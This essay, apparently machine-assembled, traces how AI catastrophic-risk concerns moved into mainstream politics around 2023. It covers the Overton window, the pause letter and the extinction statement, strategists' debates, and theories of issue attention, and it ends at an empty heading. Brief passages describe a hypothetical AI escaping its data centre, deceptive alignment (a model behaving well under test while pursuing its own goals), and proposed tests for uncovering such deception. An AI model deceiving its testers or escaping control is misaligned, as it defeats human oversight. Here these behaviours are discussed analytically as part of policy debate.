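# The 2023 evidence that AI catastrophic risk had entered mainstream politics

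## What is the Overton window, and where did AI catastrophe stand before 2023?

In 2023, many of the researchers, advocates and funders who plan how to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concluded that mainstream politics had begun to take those dangers seriously. That year, United States senators held hearings on AI, heads of government gave speeches about it, pollsters found that the public was worried, and Britain hosted an international summit. These AI risk strategists, many of whom write on the web forums LessWrong and the EA Forum, usually said that the "Overton window" had moved.

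AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or loss of human control, through accident or misuse. Existential risk is the most severe form, the possibility that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. If someone used an AI system to help start a pandemic that killed fifty million people, that would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover. Public figures often don't distinguish between the two, so it helps to check which one a speaker meant.

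### Overton's idea

The Overton window is the range of positions a politician or public figure can take at a given time without being dismissed as extreme. Joseph Overton, senior vice president of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Midland, Michigan, came up with the idea in the mid-1990s. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to explain to potential donors how an organisation that doesn't contest elections or cast votes could still influence the law. He lined up the possible policies on an issue from the least government interference to the most. The window is the stretch of neighbouring policies on that line that a politician can safely support at a given time. Lehman (2009), the colleague who built a presentation around the idea after Overton died in 2003, explains that Overton drew the line vertically so that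 nobody would confuse it with left and right.

Overton's favourite example was Michigan's schools, which Nathan Russell (2006) describes in the Mackinac Center's first essay on the window for general readers. In the 1980s, a Michigan politician could propose small changes to the rules on home schooling but could not safely support charter schools. As people heard about alternatives that had worked elsewhere, candidates found that they could back charter schools and still win. The bottom edge of the window also moved, and it became unwise to campaign for taking back the freedoms parents had gained. An idea that goes from unthinkable to policy first becomes sayable, then respectable. This can take decades, as it did in the Center's example of Candace Lightner, who founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980 after a drunk driver killed her daughter and whose campaign was followed by tough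 penalties in all fifty American states.

Lehman thinks politicians rarely move the window, and mostly react to it and then validate it. He also thinks the most durable policy changes have strong social movements behind them, and offers Prohibition as a case where the movement was too weak to sustain the policy. On that view, a senator's speech reflects where the window already stands, probably after a delay. But in an interview summarised in the Mackinac Center's *Lehman Talks Overton*, he also said that panics can push ideas into the mainstream suddenly, and pointed to the Covid lockdowns. A fast shift in the spring of 2023 could therefore have been the result of either long persuasion or a scare.

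*The Flaws of the Overton Window Theory*, in The New Republic, points out that Overton never wrote the idea down, and argues that it reveals more about the few activists who supposedly move the window than about the voters whose opinions change. This criticism applies to AI, because many of the people announcing that the window had moved had spent years trying to move it. The article also argues that a divided country has one window per party and no national window. That objection was weaker for AI in early 2023, when neither American party had settled on a position.

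Sources also disagree about how advocates move the window. According to The New Republic, Overton recommended arguing openly for the unthinkable, because people who ask for a lot get more than people who ask for a little. Nathan Russell's essay doesn't mention this tactic and instead describes research, education and the presentation of facts. *The myth of the Overton Window*, on the site Slow Boring, supports Russell's version, in which advocates persuade people that an idea is good and want to see it enacted. It calls the popular usage a mutant.

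A bigger problem for the 2023 claim is that Overton's window describes policies, while AI risk strategists mostly used the phrase for what a person could say about AI without ridicule. Both kinds of shift are real, but the fact that a public figure can tell a television audience that AI might kill everyone doesn't show that a legislator can vote to restrict AI and keep their seat.

### The record from 2014 to 2018

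By 2023, famous people had been warning about AI catastrophe for almost a decade, so the idea was less fringe at the start of that year than some of the excitement implied.

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell published an article, *Stephen Hawking*, in The Independent. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on how machines far cleverer than people might arise and run amok, and how people might control them. Bostrom called this, in a passage quoted in the University of Georgia's *Newsletter 2015*, quite possibly "the most important and most daunting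 challenge humanity has ever faced".

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, read the book and recommended it to his Twitter followers. In August 2014 he wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", in posts reproduced by Pasick (2014) in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*. He went further that October at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he likened AI to "summoning the demon". Kedmey (2014) led with that comparison in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), quotes him more fully and includes his remark that he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. He was asking for regulation, though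 vaguely, eight and a half years before the pause letter.

Hawking returned to the subject in December 2014, saying in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". In early 2015, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates replied that he was "in the camp that is concerned", though he expected the trouble to come a few decades after machines had started taking over jobs. *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*, in Quartz, includes his full answer. *Bill Gates*, in The Week, notes that only days earlier Eric Horvitz of Microsoft's research division had said he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks.

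The subject reached the White House in 2016, when Barack Obama's science office ran public workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and asked the public for comments. This work led to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 12 October 2016. The report described a scenario with "humans no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst", but said such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

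The 2016 report argued that the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified: deal with the security, privacy and safety problems already visible, and fund research on the longer-term ones. If that is right, officials don't have to decide how worried to be. But the argument fails once someone proposes a measure that makes sense only if the fears are justified, such as stopping AI development. Nobody of consequence was proposing that in 2016. The writers also thought they had time, and the covering letter called it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within twenty years.

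Obama took a similar view in a conversation with the magazine WIRED, which MIT News' *President Obama discusses artificial intelligence with Media Lab Director Joi Ito* also dates to 12 October. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on this problem, collects the relevant passages. Asked about Bostrom's book, Obama said he thought general AI was still a reasonably long way off and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. But he saw "some prudence" in settling on benchmarks that would show when general AI was getting close.

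MIRI also sampled the 161 public comments, and the extracts give a sense of respectable opinion at the time. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". The US Chamber of Commerce's respondent attributed fears of rogue AI to a misunderstanding about sentience. Stephen Smith, writing for AAAI, the field's main professional association, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of Bostrom's superintelligence, but in the same letter he asked for money to make AI safer. Bostrom, who offered four research topics he called shovel-ready, and Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, were on the other side. MIRI chose these extracts for their relevance to safety, so they don't show the balance of opinion across all 161 comments. The press still played down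 the danger. Stephanie Mlot's story (2016), *White House*, ran under a headline telling readers not to worry about killer robots.

Perhaps the best single piece of evidence that AI catastrophe was at the edge of the Overton window in those years is a joke in Hillary Clinton's memoir of the 2016 campaign. She wrote that each visit to Silicon Valley left her more alarmed about AI, and that her staff lived in fear that she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. She kept quiet about the worry as a candidate because her staff thought it would sound mad to voters. In 2017, Musk warned a meeting of American governors about the same thing, and JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Pentagon, reported that most computer scientists thought talk of existential threats "at best uninformed".

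Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who is sometimes listed among the early converts, called society unprepared for AI in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, published in The Atlantic in 2018, and asked for a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. But he mentioned machines turning on their makers mainly to say that AI was more likely to misread its instructions for lack of context. Most of the essay is about what happens to human reason when machines reach conclusions they cannot explain. It belongs in the baseline as a sign that a statesman could write about AI at length without hurting his reputation, though it is weak evidence that he could have written about extinction as safely.

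A president had discussed superintelligence in print, and a White House committee had mentioned human extinction in an official document, more than six years before AI risk strategists began celebrating the topic's entry into mainstream politics. In the spring of 2023, at least one of them wrongly claimed that no world leader had known the debate existed. But the record before 2023 includes no serving politician who wanted to do anything about the risk.

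### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI, backed by Microsoft, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Anyone with a web browser could now try a machine that wrote fluent answers on almost any subject, and the "broad chasm" that the White House committee had described between existing AI and general AI looked narrower.

The first organised demand came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, and newspapers reported it on 29 March. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.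 The Future of Life Institute also quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and argued that this point had arrived.

The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* lists Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of the AI company Stability AI among the signatories of the open letter. It also lists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, whose names counted for more among researchers. Bengio is a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Mila, his institute in Montreal, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Russell and Tegmark had been making the same argument since 2014, so Bengio's signature was bigger news.

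This proposal did not fit the 2016 argument, since nobody would halt the most advanced work in the field over ordinary privacy and security problems. It also went far beyond what governments were then prepared to offer. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) notes that on the day of the news the British government published its approach to AI, promising to "avoid heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation".

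Also on 29 March, Time published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI who had worked on the problem since 2001. He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for far too little. Business Insider put the signatures at 1,125 when it reported his objection. Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and wanted nuclear powers to make it known that they would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent them. This demand may have made a six-month pause look modest, but the reason he gave was that people hearing about the danger for the first time deserved to be told honestly what stopping it would take. His approach was therefore a form of persuasion, closer to Overton's own method than to the mutant version.

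Within days, a Fox News reporter asked about the danger at a White House press briefing, and LessWrong had a thread called *Widening Overton Window*. Some commenters in the thread worried that the public would soon lose interest.

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May, telling The New York Times that he had resigned so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had shared the Turing Award with Bengio for the work on neural networks that underlies modern AI. He had previously thought that machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away or more, but he no longer believed this. He had no petition and made no specific demand of governments.

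On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement, a single sentence declaring that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the three leading laboratories (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic) and several executives from Microsoft and Google, though none from Meta. One of the Microsoft signatories was Eric Horvitz, who had seen no great risks in 2015. Signatures like his and Hinton's are better evidence of a shift than Stuart Russell's, since Russell would have signed such a sentence in 2014.

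None of the three laboratory heads had signed the pause letter. The extinction statement was blunter about the worst outcome, but it was easier to sign because it made no specific demands of companies or governments.

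## Who said in 2023 that the window had moved, and on what evidence?

AI risk strategists began saying that the window had moved in March 2023, days before newspapers covered the pause letter, and they were still arguing about it in December. They disagreed more about what to do next than about what had happened. Their plans ranged from a campaign to halt AI development worldwide to quiet work on the wording of regulations.

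### Permission to speak

In *The Overton Window widens* (2023), Akash Wasil addressed people who feared they would look strange if they said in public that AI might overpower humanity. He listed articles from The New York Times, Time and Vox; warnings from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking; and quotations from executives at the leading AI laboratories. He also cited polling in which 55% of Americans said AI could eventually pose an existential threat, and 55% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs. Wasil concluded that his readers should worry less about seeming weird, though he allowed that speaking up could still damage someone's reputation. He did not say that any government was about to act.

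Wasil had searched for about an hour and asked his Facebook friends and some Slack channels for more examples. A search like that can find examples, but it can't show a change, because nobody had done the same search in 2022 or 2015 for comparison. Some of the examples were also weak evidence of a recent change. Hawking's warning dated from 2014, as Wasil noted. The most alarming quote from an executive, Sam Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", was from 2015. And Gates, in the essay on Wasil's list, had called the problem of AI running out of control "no more urgent today" than it was before the recent advances.

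Wasil wanted to know whether a respectable person could say such things aloud, and a few respectable people saying them is good evidence of that, with or without a trend. The list is much weaker as evidence about politics. A commenter who offered Wasil more examples wasn't really aware of any American policymaker who had discussed existential risk from AI. The best they could find was Representative Ted Lieu, who wanted a dedicated AI agency, and Senator Chris Murphy, who had tweeted that ChatGPT taught itself advanced chemistry and then had to defend himself against people who said this was wrong. Someone who had co-written one of the listed articles was pleased but thought the message was not spreading nearly fast enough.

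Some commenters did not want the window to move. One expected bad news to crowd out the good and leave the public gloomier than the real progress on AI safety justified. Another had liked AI safety when it meant making systems safe and easier to understand, but now saw a movement built on fear. This commenter wondered what would happen if the movement succeeded and governments banned open-source models.

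The LessWrong thread *Widening Overton Window*, which followed the pause letter, assumed the shift was real and asked how best to "capitalize on this sudden attention". Its opening post cited the letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time, his appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast, and remarks by several members of Congress. Some commenters doubted that the attention would last. One remembered the public conversation about Covid between February and April 2020 as fairly hopeful before it became politicised and stupid. Another urged organisations to use their political and publicity resources at once, since the 2024 election would probably poison most discussion.

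*Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, on the EA Forum, defines a risk awareness moment as the point after which concern among the relevant audiences is high enough that extreme measures against AI risk become "possible, though not inevitable". This is stricter than most of the talk of 2023 and closer to Overton's own idea, because it concerns what governments can do as well as what people can say. The post also warns that people might worry about one danger and ignore another. For instance, a public frightened of unreliable AI in nuclear weapons systems might have no view on whether machines could escape human control.

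### Colbourn's fire alarm

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would be "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can. He meant that no event would make it common knowledge that it was time to act and that acting was socially acceptable. On 2 May 2023 Greg Colbourn said that the alarm was ringing.

In *AGI rising* (2023), Colbourn dated the new era of public advocacy to the pause letter. He considered Yudkowsky's article in Time the watershed, and it made him cry because people could finally say in public what they really thought about extinction. During the three days in which Colbourn wrote most of the post, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and senior British MPs called for an international summit. Colbourn also quoted an enthusiast who had avoided the subject with non-technical friends, then raised it and found that they agreed at once.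 Colbourn predicted that a mainstream public movement would soon eclipse LessWrong and the EA Forum.

Colbourn wanted a global halt to training models larger than GPT-4, strict limits on computing power and data, the involvement of the UN Security Council, and an outcry from more than 100 million people. He told readers to lobby, demonstrate and consider civil disobedience. He thought newcomers to technical alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, should mostly drop it and campaign instead. He planned to sell a significant part of his assets to pay for the effort.

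Very little of this follows from the political evidence, which was about five weeks old. Colbourn put the chance of doom from AGI at roughly 90% and thought humanity might have only months to stop it. Someone who believes that will campaign even when there is little sign of public sympathy, and probably when there is none.

Two days later he added that he knew of basically one paper on how governments could regulate to enforce a pause, and guessed that everyone else had thought a pause too far outside the Overton window to be worth the effort. If he was right, that belief had held back policy work, and a politician won over by the pause letter in April 2023 would have found almost no worked-out policy to support.

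LessWrong readers voted Colbourn's post down to minus five within an hour. He complained that they gave their highest scores to essays on how AI would kill everyone but voted down a proposal to do something about it. One critic feared "people flailing" and thought civil disobedience would make ordinary machine-learning researchers hate the people working on alignment. Another said Colbourn should have chosen his few strongest arguments instead of including many disputed ones.

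### A warning about success

Shortly after the extinction statement, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, warned on the EA Forum that the campaign to raise awareness may have been "too successful too soon". He thought AI capable of threatening humanity was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty. But the public was hearing an urgent message, and some of the experts delivering it said such AI could arrive in five to twenty years.

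He asked readers to imagine reaching 2028 without a catastrophe. In this scenario, AI has brought benefits as well as the harms that researchers on bias and misinformation predicted. The "2023 furore" looks silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book on the exhaustion of the world's resources, came to look to many people. Politicians who staked their reputations on the subject are embarrassed, and they are harder to convince than they were in 2023, just as the real danger is beginning.

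Ó hÉigeartaigh did not think the outreach had been a mistake, and said it might prove to have been necessary. He wanted advocates to admit openly that nobody knew when the danger would come. He did not want them to gloat about winning a debate that "may well be 'lost' again in 5 years", or to antagonise researchers on present-day harms, who would quite likely end up looking right. He also suspected that most AI researchers still did not see a serious, imminent danger, despite the famous signatures.

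The replies disagreed about how people would react as AI improved. One commenter argued that even if the most dangerous systems were twenty or thirty years off, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh granted that this was "plausible-to-likely" and a strong objection to his argument. Another commenter thought people would use and like the new systems, see no disaster, and conclude that the doomsayers had slowed down something wonderful. On this view, any opposition would probably be about jobs and misinformation, and might do nothing to make AI safer.

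That exchange is more useful than most of the year's celebrations because it gives a reason the window might close again. Wasil and Colbourn had both seen growing familiarity with AI as helping their cause.

### Tegmark at six months

The six months that the pause letter had asked for ended on 22 September, and nobody had paused. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, still called the letter a success. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main aim was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many had been anxious about AI but afraid of being branded "Luddite scaremongers". In another interview, which AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the “pause” letter* reproduces from MIT Technology Review, he used the strategists' own phrase, saying the key goal was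 "to move the Overton window" and "that part was a success".

His evidence was Senate hearings, politicians who suddenly felt comfortable asking questions, a recent poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, and the summit Britain was planning for November.

Tegmark was judging his own work generously. The pause letter did not achieve what it demanded, and the Future of Life Institute conceded in its newsletter that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), the institute also credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk", which overlooks what Hawking, Musk and Tegmark himself had said since 2014.

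Still, Tegmark's account of how the letter worked is believable. If many people privately hold a view and each fears ridicule, a public letter with respected names on it lets them discover one another. People who had stayed silent in March should then have spoken up afterwards, and the heads of three leading laboratories, who had not signed the pause letter, did sign the extinction statement in May. But GPT-4 came out in the same month as the letter, and such a startling product could have prompted the same people to speak up. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) gave an outside view close to Tegmark's, judging that the organisers had lost the battle over the pause but could be winning a longer one, since the letter "helped normalize expressing deep AI fears".

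Tegmark claimed less progress on action than on discussion. He told MIT Technology Review that America still had "no meaningful regulation" and that Congress looked unlikely to pass any that year. Musk had signed the letter and then founded his own AI company. Tegmark's explanation was that Musk wanted a pause but felt he had to keep competing until there was one. He thought the heads of the other laboratories were in the same position, because a chief executive who paused alone would fall behind and be replaced by someone who wouldn't pause.

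Tegmark saw the moved window as a reason to press harder, and he wanted governments to force everyone to stop together. He called for an agency like the FDA that would make companies show their systems were safe before release, for checks on who buys large numbers of AI chips, and for clear legal liability when AI causes mass harm. According to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter"*, he also still wanted a halt to more powerful models until there were agreed safety standards.

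### Barnett and the "inattentive humanity"

Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, drew nearly the opposite lesson. He posted his argument on 1 November, the day Britain's summit opened and two days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI.

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) argued against a premise he repeatedly found in stories about how AI might go wrong, which he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In these stories, society overlooks the danger and adopts no substantial safety regulation unless people from LessWrong or effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) force a change through drastic action.

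Most writers left this premise unstated, but Marius Hobbhahn had spelled it out in 2022, in a story where someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about a thousand people, an AI model tries to escape from its data centre, and the public forgets each incident as quickly as an oil spill. Stefan Schubert objected at the time that people understand oil spills and don't expect one to be followed by a run of others, but would be far more alarmed by harm from a poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year. He had been calling the general error "sleepwalk bias" since 2016.

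Barnett thought 2023 had strengthened Schubert's case. He cited the executive order, the summit, the extinction statement, a congressional hearing and the accompanying talk of imminent legislation, the widespread coverage of language models, and the pause letter. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and its economic effects were tiny. He expected regulation to grow stricter and broader as the systems improved and more people feared losing control of them.

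Barnett also explained why so many clever people had expected AI risk to be neglected. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had described a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement", whose AI learns to rewrite itself and becomes overwhelmingly powerful within weeks or hours. In that scenario, officials have nothing to react to until it is too late. By 2023, Barnett considered this very unlikely, at least in its literal form. He expected capabilities to rise noticeably over years, giving people time to study failures and respond to them. He added that people often plan ahead and listen to experts, and that they naturally care about AI not killing everyone.

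Barnett then made a testable forecast. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had told him that he did not expect governments to adopt any testing system robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when tested while pursuing its own goals. Barnett estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Assuming AI capable of transforming society arrived before then, his estimate was 75–94%.

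Barnett suggested that regulators might require developers to test a model inside a simulation, check its answers with a separate "lie detector", or get it "drunk" by altering its internal numbers and then question it. They might also require many slightly different copies of a model, in the hope that one would be honest about the others. He did not promise that any of this would work. Whoever judges the forecast has considerable room to interpret the word "sensible", and Barnett wrote a question on the prediction site Manifold to set out the conditions.

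Barnett reasoned that if regulation was coming anyway, one more campaigner for it would add little, and the concern should be bad regulation. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. The Act made it illegal to get around digital locks even where the copying broke no law, and some critics say it discouraged research on cryptography while barely reducing piracy. Barnett therefore preferred careful, expert-guided policymaking to broad public advocacy. He wanted AI risk specialists to work on problems governments would probably miss, such as the values of AI systems drifting over the long term.

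Barnett's argument is weakest where it moves from political attention to law. Two of his items, the order and the summit, were acts of governments, but the order was two days old and the summit had barely started. The rest were things people had said. To conclude that strong regulation would come "by default", he needed to know how often such talk leads to legislation. He told a commenter that he expected governments to regulate most scary new technologies, which is a reasonable starting point, but he didn't count any cases.

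### "Slightly encouraging"

In the comments, Harrison Durland asked for case studies, or a base rate, to support the argument that a lot of political gesturing means real action will follow soon. He agreed that the previous few weeks should have made anyone who expected governments to do nothing useful less sure. He still feared that officials would delay the action, weaken it or divert it to lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis.

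Other commenters were more impressed. One, writing as JWS, called AI risk a "semi-mainstream political issue" and said this could not be undone. Sammy Martin pointed to Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which planned to test whether models could deceive their human operators. He said a major government was paying to look for deceptive alignment even though no one had yet seen a real case of it. This was the best concrete support anyone offered for Barnett's forecast, though funding a test falls short of requiring companies to pass it.

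People also disagreed about who deserved the credit. Barnett thought the timing strongly suggested that impressive language models had prompted the political response, without any special push from effective altruists. Ulrik Horn suspected that the movement's years of funding and research had helped, and Siebe Rozendal added that this groundwork had made it easier for scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to read the arguments and speak openly. The cause matters for strategy because if advocates moved the window themselves, it may move back when they stop. If ChatGPT moved it, they can probably turn to other work without it moving back much.

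On LessWrong, one commenter found the government moves only "slightly encouraging", though they had become a little more hopeful that governments might eventually coordinate to halt AI development entirely. The commenter argued that AI developers could not explain how their systems worked or predict what would happen if they changed something, as engineers on other dangerous projects usually could. Until AI developers could do so, "little short of a Stop" would reduce the commenter's alarm much. Colbourn, replying to Barnett on the EA Forum, was troubled that a moratorium had not been under consideration at the summit.

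Oliver Habryka and Nate Soares discussed the same question after the order and the summit, in *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?* Habryka saw institutions being set up to measure AI and many things being labelled "AI safety", but said "nothing actually concrete has happened", and he did not expect the labs to slow down over the next year. He recalled the excitement when Musk first took an interest in AI risk, which had turned out badly. Soares, of MIRI, was harsher. He thought governments had given the issue more "lip-service" than he had predicted, and that this roughly doubled humanity's chances, "from ~0% to ~0%".

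Soares drew a good comparison with the uranium committee that the American government set up in 1939, which he described as bumbling and time-wasting. The Manhattan Project came later. Unserious attention sometimes becomes serious, but it is hard to tell in the first year whether it will. Soares said that people who took the danger seriously would no longer talk about when they would pause, but about what could justify building bigger systems.

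Habryka was more hopeful. He thought rich countries were very good at stifling new industries with regulation, and that AI might be slowed as many others had been, without a large change in public opinion. He thought this might gain humanity another ten years. Soares doubted it, because a rule about large amounts of computing power could become useless as soon as someone found a more efficient way to train models. If Habryka was right, useful regulation could arrive without much of a shift in the Overton window.

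Wasil returned to the subject in December with better evidence than he had in March. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023) describes the fifty to seventy meetings he held with congressional staff in May and June. He came away thinking that "the Overton Window is extremely wide" in Washington. Congress had no settled views on AI, many staffers seemed to want to learn, and many asked whether he had draft legislation to show them. He did not know how long this would last.

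A commenter who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018 agreed that the curiosity was unusual but thought Wasil had overestimated how wide the window was. In their experience, offices hired many staffers because they were good at pretending to listen. The commenter also said that military officials in both the United States and China were almost certainly pursuing AI for their own purposes. By his own account, Wasil had usually mentioned loss of control and superintelligence within a longer list of threats, without emphasising them, so his meetings are good evidence that staffers would discuss AI but much weaker evidence that they would discuss extinction.

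### Opposite plans from the same events

By the end of the year, people had cited the pause letter and politicians' sudden interest as reasons to speak more freely, to demand a worldwide halt, to prepare for a backlash, and to leave public campaigning alone. Much of the disagreement was about how soon dangerous AI would arrive and how hard alignment would be, rather than about politics. JWS observed that if dangerous AI is coming soon and alignment is very hard, bad regulation does nothing to avert the disaster. If there is more time and the problem is easier, the main worry may be a law that backfires. Barnett acknowledged that his objections to the more drastic proposals often depended on how difficult he thought alignment was, so new evidence about the Senate or the polls was unlikely to settle his disagreement with Colbourn. In April 2024, Barnett's *Quick takes* listed the views that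 made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less inclined to support heavy regulation.

In the spring, the writers mostly counted articles and famous names as evidence, but by November they were judging what governments had done. Polls appear only in Wasil's first list and Tegmark's interview. Barnett made the broadest claim about how society would respond but cited no poll for it.

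| Text | News coverage | Experts and public figures | Polls | Legislators or their staff | Governments | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil, March | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| *Widening Overton Window*, spring | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| Colbourn, May | Yes | Yes | – | Yes (British MPs) | – | – |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh, after the extinction statement | – | Yes | – | – | Yes (promises to examine the issue) | – |
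| Tegmark, interviewed by Albergotti, September | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes (planned) |
| Barnett, November | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes (executive order) | Yes |
| Habryka and Soares, after the summit | – | – | – | – | Yes (executive order) | Yes |
| Wasil, December | – | – | – | Yes (his own meetings) | – | – |

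## How can lasting commitment be told from passing attention?

Harrison Durland wanted to know how often a burst of political gestures leads to real action. Political scientists have studied the closely related question of what happens to an issue after the public notices it since at least the early 1970s. Their work helps to separate passing attention from lasting commitments, meaning laws, budgets, public bodies and binding duties that outlast the news coverage and the politicians who created them.

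### When the public loses interest

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that Americans rarely pay close attention to any domestic problem for long, even if it is important and unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. First, only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Then something dramatic, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, alarms the public, who also feel confident that the problem can be fixed soon. Next, people learn how much money a solution would take and what those who benefit from the way things are would have to sacrifice. Interest then declines as people get discouraged, frightened of the subject, or bored. Finally, the problem stays in the background, though interest occasionally revives.

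Downs thought public interest in an issue could have lasting effects even after it faded. While interest is high, governments may set up new institutions and programmes, which he wrote "almost always persist". His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the War on Poverty and still running in 1972, when poverty was no longer a central public issue. But Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, although Head Start, a preschool programme that began there, outlived both.

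AI catastrophe fits Downs's theory only partly. He expected the cycle where a problem hurts a minority much more than everyone else, where the arrangements behind it benefit many people or a powerful few, and where the problem is not exciting or no longer exciting. AI companies and their customers benefit from AI. But a catastrophe would hurt nearly everyone, even though it had hurt no one by 2023, and new products kept AI exciting. Downs also thought that conditions were usually far worse before the public noticed a problem than afterwards, whereas AI risk strategists expect the danger to grow as systems improve, which could revive lost interest.

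Interest can also fade in the way Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described in his 2023 warning about a campaign that succeeded too soon. The public stops believing in the problem because the disaster hasn't come, rather than giving up because the solution costs too much, as in Downs's account. This loss of belief would probably do more harm to the cause, since people who give up because of the cost may still think the warning was right.

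The political scientist John Kingdon was more interested in how officials choose what to work on. According to SuperSummary's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a guide to his 1984 book of the same name, he drew on 247 interviews conducted from 1976 to 1979. Kingdon described three streams of activity: problems, policy proposals and politics, which includes the national mood and changes of government. Now and then there is a chance to join all three, and he called this a policy window. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who work with Kingdon's framework today, describe the opportunity as often fleeting. (A policy window is a period of time, unlike an Overton window.)

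Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists what closes a policy window according to Kingdon, including a crisis passing, a key person leaving and people deciding that nothing will happen. A window can also close because the problem seems to have been fixed, or because no single proposal emerges. This last was a real danger for AI in the spring of 2023, when there was so little worked-out policy to adopt that officials could have stayed worried and still missed their chance.

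In a third account, *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones argue that policy changes little for long periods and then a great deal at once, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. In the quiet periods, opposing pressures offset each other and policy stays roughly where it is. During a burst, change leads to more change, as when politicians talk about an issue because the public is worried, and the public worries more because politicians are talking about it. Governments create new institutions during these bursts and redesign or dismantle old ones. Afterwards, specialists can run the policy for years without much public attention.

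An issue that drops out of the news hasn't necessarily failed. Downs thinks it usually means that people have seen how much they would have to give up to solve the problem and are unwilling to do so. For Kingdon, the chance to act has passed for now, and what matters is whether anyone used it. Baumgartner and Jones allow for a happier explanation, that an institution may now handle the issue routinely, though a later burst of attention could destroy that institution too.

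The same doubt applies to opinion polls. Baumgartner and Jones cite the political scientist Christopher Wlezien's argument that the public becomes more conservative when policy gets too liberal for it, and vice versa. If opinion about AI works like this, support for new rules could fall because governments had already adopted some.

### What bursts of attention leave behind

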